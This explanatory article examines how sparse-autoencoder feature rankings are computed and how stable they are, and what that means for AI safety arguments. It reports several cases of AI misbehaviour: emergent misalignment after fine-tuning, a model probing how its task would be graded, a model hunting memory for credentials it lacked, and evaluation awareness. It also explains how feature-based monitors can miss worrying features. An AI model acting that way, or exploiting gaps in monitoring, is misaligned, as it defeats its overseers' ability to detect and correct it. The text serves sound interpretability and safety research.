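# How stable are the feature rankings that AI safety arguments rely on?

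## How a list of important features is made

A feature ranking lists the internal components of a language model in order of how strongly each appears to influence a chosen behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their inner workings, make these lists because a model has far too many components to inspect one by one. For example, Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI used rankings to look for the components behind a model's harmful answers (*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, 2025). Researchers typically study only the top of the list, so their conclusions depend on which components reach it. That depends on several choices they make when turning the model's raw internal numbers into a list of perhaps a hundred items.

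### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of numbers that the next layer takes as input. In GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, this vector has 768 entries. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

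The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Each direction is a feature, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Dictionaries are large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes one with 16 million features, trained on the activations of GPT-4.

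An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix and adds constants, which gives every feature a raw encoder score. A sparsity rule then sets most of these scores to zero, and what remains are the feature activations z₁, z₂ and so on. The decoder adds the features back together:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts both halves until the reconstruction x̂ is close to x, but the match is never perfect. In the SAEs used in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the remaining error made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. No feature on the list can account for any part of a behaviour that depends on this error, so Marks and colleagues score the error as an extra item beside the features.

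Three sparsity rules are common. Suppose five features have encoder scores of 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5.

- **ReLU** zeroes the negative scores and keeps the other four. To hold the number of active features down, training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). The penalty falls on the size of activations as well as their number, so it also shrinks the ones worth keeping.
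- **TopK** keeps a fixed number of the largest scores. With the number set at two, 3.0 and 1.2 survive. Gao and colleagues favoured this rule because it needs no penalty and reconstructs activations better at the same sparsity.
- **JumpReLU**, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, gives each feature its own learned threshold and leaves scores above it unchanged. With every threshold at 0.5, three features survive. The penalty in training counts active features and ignores their size.

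(The number in TopK, which limits how many features are active on one token, has nothing to do with the k of a top-k list, which limits how many features a researcher reports.)

The usual reasons for preferring features to neurons are that people can interpret them and that fewer are needed to account for a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues found both advantages in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. On a grammar task, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

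The second advantage now looks weaker. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same grammar benchmark on the larger Llama 3.1 8B and used the neurons from earlier in each layer, before the layer mixes them together. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's performance almost perfectly, matching SAE features. Part of that gain came from the choice of neurons and part from a different scoring method. With the older method, neurons still performed somewhat worse than SAE features, so even the comparison between features and neurons depends on the scoring method.

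### Scoring a feature

To score features, a researcher first needs a number m that measures the behaviour. For grammar, m might be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", and for harmful advice, the log-probability of a particular harmful answer. The most direct test of a feature is ablation, in which the researcher removes the feature's contribution from the activation, leaves everything else unchanged, reruns the rest of the model and measures how far m falls.

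"Remove" needs a definition, because something has to take the place of the feature's activation zᵢ. Call the replacement the baseline rᵢ. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the feature's average over many prompts. Activation patching takes the value from a second prompt, such as the same sentence with a plural subject in place of a singular one. These are different experiments and can give different answers. Zero, for example, may be a value that a component almost never takes, and the model can then break for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. In each case the effect of ablating feature i is

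Eᵢ = m(x) − m(x + (rᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ)

and a positive value means that the feature was supporting the behaviour.

Ablating components one at a time takes a lot of compute because each one needs its own rerun. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (*AtP*, 2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron positions in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with two million features. Ablating each feature once on each of 70 sampled answers would take 140 million reruns.

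Attribution patching replaces the reruns with an estimate from calculus. Let g be the gradient of m at x, meaning the vector of slopes that tells how fast m changes as each entry of x changes. Taylor's theorem expands m around x for a small edit v:

m(x + v) = m(x) + g·v + ½ vᵀHv + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change. Ablation makes the edit v = (rᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ. Put that into the expansion, drop everything after the linear term, and the effect becomes

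Eᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − rᵢ)(g·dᵢ)

The attribution score is the distance of the feature's activation from its baseline, times the slope of m along the feature's direction. A feature scores high only if it is active relative to the baseline and m is sensitive to it. The gradient g is the same for all features, so once it has been computed, each further feature takes only one small multiplication. According to Kramár and colleagues, the whole calculation for a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

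Dupre la Tour and Mossing skip the encoder and replace zᵢ with the projection x·dᵢ, the length of the activation along the feature's direction. This is simpler, but a dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so the directions overlap and a feature can have a sizeable projection even when it is inactive in the SAE.

To see when the estimate works, suppose m is the sum of two S-shaped curves, σ(z₁) + σ(z₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Both baselines are zero.

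Feature 1 has an activation of 0.4. Ablating it lowers m on the feature's own curve from σ(0.4) = 0.599 to σ(0) = 0.500, so its true effect is 0.099. The slope at 0.4 is 0.240, so the attribution score is 0.4 × 0.240 = 0.096, about 3% below the true effect.

Feature 2 has an activation of 6. Its true effect is σ(6) − σ(0) = 0.498, five times that of feature 1. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the score is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. That is less than a thirtieth of the true effect, and it wrongly ranks feature 2 below feature 1.

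Integrated gradients fixes this failure. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed averaging the slope at many points between the baseline and the actual value. For feature 2, ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 5.4 have an average slope of 0.095, which gives a score of 0.57. This puts feature 2 back in first place, although the score is still 15% too high because ten points approximate the curve only roughly. With more points, the score converges on the true value of 0.498.

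The repair costs more and brings choices of its own. Marks and colleagues used ten points, so ten gradients in place of one, and had to repeat the process for components that feed into each other. By the estimate of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scoring every attention head separately in this way takes about 25 GPU-days per task in models of eight billion parameters or more. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.)

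Attribution methods can also divide credit differently when several components move from their baselines together. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. Integrated gradients credits the first input with the entire output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Ablating either input alone takes the output to zero, so ablation gives each of them full credit. All three results are exact, but they measure different things, so a ranking built on one need not match a ranking built on another.

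For SAE features in real models, the first-order score is often accurate. Zhang and Wang compared it with exact patching for about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, and found correlations of 0.9996 and 0.9999. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested four pairs of models and SAEs. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect in 91–97% of cases.

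Neither result guarantees that a list is in the right order, though. A correlation over thousands of features mostly reflects the few with very large effects, and a correct sign doesn't determine a feature's rank. On the same name task, Zhang and Wang found an attention head that ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. Kramár and colleagues attribute such underestimates to saturation and cancellation. Saturation, as in the example above, is common in attention. Cancellation occurs when a component has a positive effect by one route and a negative effect by another, so that a small error in either can bring the estimated total close to zero.

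### From scores to a top-k list

The formula gives one score for each feature at each token of each prompt. A list needs one score per feature, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing first average over the tokens of a prompt. They then sample two answers to the same prompt, one that shows the unwanted behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtract the second answer's score from the first's. This removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as their topic. Finally, they average the differences over all pairs (35 in one case study and 148 in another).

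Other researchers average differently. When prompts follow a fixed template, Marks and colleagues keep token positions separate, so the same feature on the subject and on the verb counts as two items. For free text, they add up a feature's effects across positions. If signed effects are averaged, a feature that raises m by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half scores zero and would sit near the bottom of the list. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, so that feature would score 1.

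The last step is to sort the features and choose a cutoff, but the procedure does not determine where the cutoff should be. Dupre la Tour and Mossing keep the top 100 of about two million. Marks and colleagues keep everything above a threshold, which they adjust to suit their purpose. For a case study, they set it high enough to leave 86 items, few enough for a person to label by hand. Those items reproduced only about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

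Researchers often check the features that make the list with real interventions, either by ablation or by steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. This catches features that scored too high but not influential ones that scored too low, because those never made the list. Kramár and colleagues suggest looking for those by patching random subsets of the remaining components.

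Much of the evidence on stability concerns circuits rather than feature lists. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. Researchers usually choose it the same way they choose a list of features, but they rank connections instead. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and other blocks. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) scores each one with a gradient formula like the one above. It describes taking the top n by absolute score as the simplest selection rule, but uses a greedy search that gave better circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) keeps the top 200 components.

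Circuits and feature lists are produced with very similar scores, averaging and cutoffs, so a result about circuits is fair evidence about feature lists, but only by analogy. The main difference is that heads and connections are fixed parts of the model, while features come from a separately trained SAE, and retraining the SAE can produce different ones.

In an attribution graph, the nodes are features and the connections are estimates of one feature's effect on another. The sparsity rule in TopK SAEs, which keeps only the k largest activations, adds a further error to these estimates. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) zeroed single features in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, and in 74–89% of cases this changed which features were active at the next layer. The usual first-order estimate assumes that the same features stay active, so it misses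 every feature that enters or drops out.

### Where the list can change

Someone who repeats the procedure could end up with a different list. They might use other prompts, other sampled answers to the same prompts, a different scoring formula, or the same formula with a different baseline. They might cut the list at 50 or 200 features instead of 100. If they train the dictionary again, the features themselves may differ, and the two lists can't be compared until someone works out which features correspond.

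Retraining changes the dictionary because training involves chance. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and it determines the SAE's starting weights and sometimes the order of the training data. Repeating a run with the same seed, data and settings should produce the same SAE, apart from small hardware effects, but a new seed changes the starting weights, and the SAE may learn different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the seed. Li separates the two sources of chance. Six of his training runs differ in their starting weights, while two more share their starting weights but use different data orders.

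The bootstrap is the standard tool for testing how much a ranking depends on the choice of prompts. For a ranking based on 35 pairs of answers, researchers draw 35 pairs at random from those 35, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some pairs appear two or three times and about 13 on average don't appear at all. They recompute the ranking from this new sample and repeat the process, say, 1,000 times. If a feature reaches the top 100 in nearly every repetition, its place doesn't depend on a few lucky prompts, but if it gets there in only half of them, it might. The dictionary and the scoring formula stay fixed throughout, so a bootstrap over prompts doesn't measure how a new seed or a different formula would change the list.

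## What safety arguments take from the list

How much an unstable list matters depends on whether people's conclusions rest on a single feature, the whole list, or what is missing from it. The OpenAI study by Dupre la Tour and Mossing is a good first example because it uses the ranking in a simple form and reports a striking result.

### One feature at the top of two lists

When developers fine-tune a model on bad advice about one narrow subject, it sometimes starts giving malicious answers about other subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers studied it by listing the SAE features whose activation differed most before and after fine-tuning, then steering with each one to see which changed the model's behaviour. Steering with every feature would have taken too much compute, so they didn't test any cause that wasn't on the list, and the features that change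 most aren't necessarily the ones that cause the misalignment.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore ranked features by attribution, which needs only one model. Their first case study, the one with 35 pairs of answers, used a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information. To get a rough idea of what each of the top 100 features represented, they looked up the output tokens closest to its direction. The top feature was close to "outrage", the second to "murdering" and the fourth to "fraudulent".

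The researchers then steered with each of the 100 features separately, either away from misalignment in the misaligned model or toward it in another model that behaved well. GPT-5 graded the new answers, and the researchers compared each feature's effect with the typical effect of steering with random features. Many of the features reduced misalignment in the first model or produced it in the second.

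For comparison, the researchers made another top 100 from the features whose activation differed most between the two models. Fewer of these could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was smaller. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar gap in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also in the top ten by ablation, compared with only three of the ten most active features. The paper describes the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

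The other OpenAI case study used a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The study used 148 pairs, and attribution again found more features that could steer the behaviour.

The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", came first in both case studies. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than steering with any other feature on the attribution or activation lists. The feature responds most strongly to long political arguments, and steering with it makes the model's writing aggressive and inflammatory.

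This agreement is very unlikely to be luck, because the SAE has about two million features. But both rankings used the same SAE and the same formula, so a quirk of either could have put the same feature first twice. The steering results show that the feature has an effect, but the two behaviours may still have different causes. For example, a feature that makes any text more extreme might raise a grader's score for many kinds of bad behaviour. The 53% and 40% effects are also the largest of many noisy measurements, and the largest tend to shrink when someone repeats the measurements.

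The post reports several useful checks: newly sampled answers, steering in both directions, a comparison with random features, and a second behaviour. It doesn't report any tests with resampled answer pairs, a second SAE or a second attribution formula. It also doesn't report how many of the other 99 features the two lists share. The evidence for the top feature is therefore much better than the evidence for the list as a whole. The results don't show whether the 80th feature would have made the top 100 with a different set of 35 pairs.

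### Features that fine-tuning turns down

Earlier work had concentrated on features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and had found several that represented misaligned personas. OpenAI's follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), used the same ranking by activation difference to select the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. It steered the misaligned models with each one to see whether restoring it would also restore good behaviour.

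Steering with several features re-aligned the misaligned models. The strongest was the one whose activation had fallen furthest. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, while the other re-aligning features made answers less coherent. This feature is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, and OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

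The ten strongest re-aligning features show how much a cutoff can matter. Ranked from the largest fall in activation to the smallest, they were at positions 1, 66, 75, 135, 249, 278, 348, 505, 860 and 950. The ranking was informative, since half of them were in the first quarter of the list. But a top 100 would have included only three of the ten. Two were in the last 150 places, so others may well rank beyond 1,000. A researcher who looked only at features that became more active would have missed all ten.

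Persona features also appear in models from other developers. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on bad medical advice. At each layer they studied, they compared the average change in activations with the directions of 131,072 SAE features and kept the 200 closest matches. These included features for evil characters, psychological manipulation and sarcasm. Removing ten hand-picked features from a single layer significantly reduced, but did not eliminate, misaligned answers.

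Those results came from one fine-tuning run per model. When a reader asked whether another run might produce a different top 200, the author fine-tuned each model with three seeds and said that the feature sets looked fairly stable. This preliminary check varied only the fine-tuning, not the SAEs. The choice of SAE does seem to matter. The researchers compared four SAEs trained on different data mixtures, and those trained on pre-training text yielded substantially fewer misalignment-related features than those trained on chats.

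### Features in system cards

Developers also use features when they assess their models before release. They publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes experimenting with attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for its alignment assessment.

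The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives more detail. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer of the model, about two-thirds of the way through, using a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers then chose features in several ways:

- In some cases, they used gradient attribution to find features that influenced an output.
- For monitoring, they started with a list of concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and used pairs of contrasting examples to find features that matched. They added other features that had stood out in individual transcripts.
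- For experiments on destructive actions, they picked features whose interpretations suggested that they might be relevant.

Only the first of these produces the kind of ranking that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used. The others depend more on what the researchers thought to look for.

The monitoring system flagged a transcript if any chosen feature's activity exceeded the 99th percentile of a calibration set. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active while the model searched a filesystem for information about how its task would be graded. Because the system checks chosen features, it needs each one to keep responding to the same thing, but it doesn't need a stable top 100.

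The card reports 95% confidence intervals for its steering experiments. These show how much a chosen feature's measured effect might vary across scenarios or resampled answers, but not how much the choice of feature might vary. The card's description of its methods doesn't mention a second SAE or a repeat of the selection. Anthropic also used emotion vectors, which are directions it derived from stories about characters feeling particular emotions. These could have provided another check, but Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that the card doesn't report emotion vectors and SAE features together for the episodes most relevant to alignment.

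Anthropic has since used other tools. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, like the earlier card for Claude Opus 5, relies on natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description. An AI investigator reads these descriptions alongside the transcript and looks for places where the model's internal state differs from what the model wrote. Claude groups the findings, and people review the groups. This avoids the top-k list, but researchers still need to know whether a second investigation would produce the same findings.

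### An early warning about safety cases

Anthropic's researchers were cautious about this kind of evidence from the start. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) described features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, and showed that amplifying some safety-related features changed the model's behaviour. But Templeton and colleagues wrote that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety".

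They also argued that interpretability could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, only if the analysis remained valid in situations unlike those that researchers had studied. They raised the problem of unstable dictionaries as well, since some results might change if an SAE grouped concepts related to dishonesty differently, although they had seen no evidence of this at the time.

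*Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the possibility that suppressing certain features could one day provide "high assurance" that Claude won't help with weapons. That is a much stronger claim than that one feature affects one behaviour. Safety arguments based on feature lists make at least four kinds of claim, and each depends on a different result staying the same when researchers repeat the analysis.

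### "This feature causes the behaviour"

The claim about the "provocative" feature is of this kind. It requires that intervening on the same feature, with new prompts and newly sampled answers, moves the behaviour in the same direction and by a similar amount. The feature could fall from 1st to 80th, and every other feature on the list could change, without undermining the claim. It would need to keep outranking the other features only if the claim were that it is the *strongest* cause.

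Retraining the SAE can't refute the claim that adding a feature's direction makes the model more hostile, because researchers can save that direction and keep steering with it whatever the new SAE learns. But people who make this claim often also mean that the model itself has a distinct "provocative" component. If it does, a retrained SAE ought to find a similar direction with a similar effect.

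The effect of steering a feature can also depend on how strongly it is steered. In one episode from the Mythos Preview card, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it lacked. When Anthropic turned down a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less and did the task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up moderately also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it. A causal claim therefore has to specify a range of strengths across which the effect has the same direction.

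Steering also shows only that a feature *can* cause a behaviour. To show that it *did* cause the behaviour in a particular answer, researchers need to remove the feature where it was naturally active and see whether the behaviour goes away.

### "These features cover most of the causes"

A developer who hopes to prevent a behaviour by suppressing the top 100 features needs the list's combined effect to stay the same, though individual features on it can change.

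Suppose that suppressing a list of 100 features cuts the rate of bad answers from 40% to 10%. A second analysis produces a list that shares only 60 features with the first, but suppressing it also cuts the rate to about 10%. The claim that the procedure finds most of the causes still holds, although neither list should be called the only mechanism. If suppressing the second list cuts the rate only to 30%, the procedure doesn't reliably find most of the causes. The claim also requires that suppressing the first list still reduces bad answers on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

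Testing features one at a time can't establish coverage. Suppose the behaviour depends on the larger of two activations, both equal to 1. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so neither feature would rank highly. But removing both takes the value to zero, so together they are responsible for the whole behaviour.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with each feature separately, so their results give little evidence about whether the list includes all the features that matter. The open-weight experiment tested this more directly by removing ten features together, and some misalignment remained. OpenAI's work on assistant features gives another reason to doubt that the list is complete, because an accurate list of the features that become more active can still leave out an effective way to reverse the behaviour.

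### "Nothing worrying ranks high"

This claim treats the absence of worrying features from the list as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses similar reasoning when it argues, from the company's alignment assessment as a whole, that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to be present without being known. The same argument made from a feature list requires the list to stay free of worrying features each time researchers repeat the analysis.

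Even that isn't enough. A list could be clean every time because the method is bad at finding the feature in question. The claim also requires that if a worrying feature *were* driving the behaviour, it would nearly always make the list. Suppose such a feature would reach the top 100 in a fraction p of repeated analyses. The chance that n independent analyses would all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.6, the feature has a 40% chance of being absent from a single list, but only about a 1% chance of being absent from every one of five lists.

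This calculation is reassuring only if the repeats vary whatever might have hidden the feature. New prompts don't help if the SAE never learned a feature for the relevant concept, or if the scoring formula consistently underestimates that feature. Missing features are a serious possibility. Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary with 34 million features, about 65% of which never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. They thought they were quite likely still orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features.

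The prompts must also bring out the behaviour. If a model behaves well throughout testing, researchers have no bad answers to analyse, and the features that would produce bad answers elsewhere may be inactive.

Researchers usually decide whether a feature is worrying from its label, so the labels have to be stable as well. Even a stable label may be misleading. One of the features that re-aligned OpenAI's models responds to sad news, a label that doesn't suggest a protective role. Templeton and colleagues note that a model might also use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. The labels in a list are therefore weak evidence of either danger or safety, even when an alarming one ranks near the top.

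Of the four claims, this one seems to require the most from the method, because a failure to find the feature looks exactly like a safe result. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. They also say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the important failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

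### "The list changed between the two models"

Researchers compare two models' lists to learn what fine-tuning did, or whether a new version of a model is more dangerous than the last. The comparison is evidence of a difference between the models only if their lists differ more than repeated lists for the same model do.

Suppose two analyses of one model, using different prompts, share 70 of their top 100 features. If the lists for the old and new models share 68, there is little sign that anything has changed, but if they share only 20, something probably has. Either number is hard to interpret without the repeated analysis of one model. The comparison also needs a common dictionary, or some way to match corresponding features.

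A claim about a particular kind of training also needs a control. In the open-weight study, many misalignment-related features also became stronger in a model fine-tuned on *good* medical advice, although usually by less, so some of the change came from fine-tuning in general. If the study had compared only the original model and the one trained on bad advice, all of the change would have seemed to come from the bad advice.

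Finally, a feature has to play the same role in both models. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed during post-training, and had difficulty finding a clear relationship between a feature's causal effect and the change in its activation. A feature could therefore keep its place in a ranking by activation while its influence on behaviour changed, or move far up or down the ranking without changing the model's behaviour.

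The same standard applies when researchers replace the list with a single number. Anthropic used a judge and an investigator with interpretability tools to score Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model treats a situation as a test and lets this affect its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. To tell whether that seven-point increase reflects a change in the model, researchers need to know, among other things, how much the figure varies when the same investigator and judge assess the same model twice.

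## Measuring how far two lists agree

Suppose a researcher ranks a dictionary's 16,384 features twice, using different prompts, and keeps the top 100 each time. The two lists share 60 features. Whether that is good agreement depends partly on the measure, and papers use several measures that aren't interchangeable.

### Counting shared features

The simplest measure is the shared fraction c/k, where c is the number of features in common and k is the length of each list. Here it is 0.60. The Jaccard index divides c by the number of features that appear on either list:

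J = c / (2k − c) = 60 / 140 = 0.43

For lists of equal length, the two measures give the same information on different scales. A Jaccard index of 0.82 means that two top-100 lists share 90 features, and 0.33 means that they share 50. Reading 0.43 as "43% of the features survived" therefore underestimates the agreement. With more than two lists, researchers usually average the index over all pairs. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) does this for circuits.

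Neither measure accounts for order. A feature that drops from 100th place to 101st lowers the index as much as one that drops from 1st to 10,000th.

The length of the lists also affects the index. Replacing one feature in one of two identical lists lowers the index from 1 to 0.98 for a top 100, but to 0.82 for a top ten and 0.50 for a top three. If the lists have different lengths, the index can't reach 1. When a score threshold leaves 50 features in one analysis and 100 in another, the index can't exceed 0.5, even if all 50 are on the longer list.

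Long lists have the opposite problem, because they overlap by chance. If both lists are random draws from n features, each feature on the first has a k/n chance of being on the second, so the expected number in common is k²/n. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, that gives:

| Length of each list | Features shared by chance | Typical Jaccard index of two random lists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |
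| 100 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 0.03 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 0.33 |

Two top-100 lists that share 60 features have about a hundred times as many in common as chance would predict. But if two lists of 8,192 features have an index of 0.33, they overlap no more than they would by chance.

### Correcting for chance

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, subtracts the chance overlap from both the observed overlap and the largest possible one:

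(c − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (60 − 0.61) / (100 − 0.61) = 0.598

The corrected index is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for random ones, whatever their length. In Kuncheva's example, two runs each rank ten features. Their top-nine lists have a Jaccard index of 0.80, but only because any two lists of nine features out of ten must share at least eight. The corrected index is −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

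For a top 100 out of 16,384, the correction barely changes the result. It matters more if most features could not have made the list, for example because they were inactive on every prompt and scored zero. If only 400 features are active, two random lists of 100 active features would share 25 on average, and the corrected index for 60 shared features drops to 0.47. A chance-corrected figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which features it counted as candidates.

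Kuncheva's index works only for lists of equal length. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 stability measures and found that none had all five of the properties they wanted. These included handling lists of different lengths, correcting for chance, and reaching the maximum only when all the lists are identical. Their own measure starts from each feature's selection frequency pᵢ, the share of M repeated lists that include it:

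Φ = 1 − (Σ sᵢ²) / (k̄(1 − k̄/n)), where sᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · M/(M − 1)

Here k̄ is the average list length. The variance sᵢ² is zero for a feature on every list or on none, and largest for a feature on half of them. In the running example, M is 2. The 60 shared features have zero variance, and the 80 features on only one list have a variance of 0.5 each, for a total of 40. Φ is then 1 − 40/99.4 = 0.598. This equals Kuncheva's index, as it always does when the lists have equal length.

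Nogueira and colleagues also derive a confidence interval for Φ, which helps researchers tell whether a difference in stability between two procedures could be due to chance. They interpret Φ using a scale from research on agreement between raters, where values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. These cutoffs are conventions and aren't based on how stable a ranking must be to support a safety argument.

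A single number can also leave out the most useful information, which is how often each feature is selected. Suppose that 60 features appear on every one of many lists, while the other 40 places go to different features each time. Φ is about 0.60. It is also about 0.60 if 167 features each appear on 60% of the lists, but then no feature reliably makes the list. Two lists are not enough to tell these cases apart, which requires more repeats and a report of the selection frequencies.

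### Taking order into account

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. If feature i moves by Δᵢ places between them, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ Δᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones, but it gives no extra weight to the top of the list. In *On the Use of Spearman’s Rho to Measure the Stability*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown compare a ranking of five features with two others. One differs only in swapping the bottom two features and the other only in swapping the top two, and ρ is 0.9 in both cases.

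When two lists rank thousands of features, ρ is almost useless for judging whether their top 100s agree. Suppose there are 16,384 features. If those in places 1–100 swapped with those in places 101–200, the two top 100s would have nothing in common, but ρ would be 0.999997. If the top 100 stayed the same and the rest fell in random order, ρ would be about 0.02.

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed it for lists that have only some members in common, such as results from different search engines. It takes the shared fraction A_d of the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on, and computes a weighted average:

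RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink with depth. With p = 0.9, the first ten depths receive 65% of the weight. If the 60 shared features occupy places 1–60 on both lists, in the same order, the rank-biased overlap is above 0.99. If they occupy places 41–100 instead, so the two top 40s share no features, the rank-biased overlap is below 0.01. The Jaccard index is 0.43 in both cases.

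The drawback is that someone has to choose p. Values closer to 1 give more weight to items further down the lists and would bring these two results closer together, so figures based on different values of p aren't comparable.

### Matching features from two dictionaries

So far, the researcher could recognise a shared feature by its number. That doesn't work for dictionaries trained with different seeds, because feature 512 in one has no connection to feature 512 in the other.

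Most matching rules compare decoder directions. Since these have length one, the cosine of the angle between two of them is dᵢ·d′ⱼ, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Under the usual rule, two features match if their cosine is at least 0.7, meaning the angle between them is at most about 46 degrees. That is a loose standard for calling two features the same, but it is far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given feature. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, computes a baseline of this kind by matching two random dictionaries.

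A best-match rule pairs each feature with the closest one in the other dictionary, even if several features end up with the same partner. A one-to-one rule allows each partner only once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose two dictionaries have three features each, with these cosines between their decoder directions:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
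| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| a₃ | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Under the best-match rule, a₁ and a₂ both match b₁, and a₃ matches b₂, so 100% of the first dictionary's features reappear. Under the one-to-one rule, a₂ is paired with b₃, with a cosine of 0.20, so only 67% reappear. A stricter rule also requires the encoder directions to agree. If they agree closely for a₁ and b₁ but have a cosine of 0.5 for a₃ and b₂, only a₁ passes and the figure drops to 33%.

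Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a strict rule of this kind in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They count a feature as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. The encoder direction matters because two features with the same decoder direction can have very different attribution scores if they respond to different tokens.

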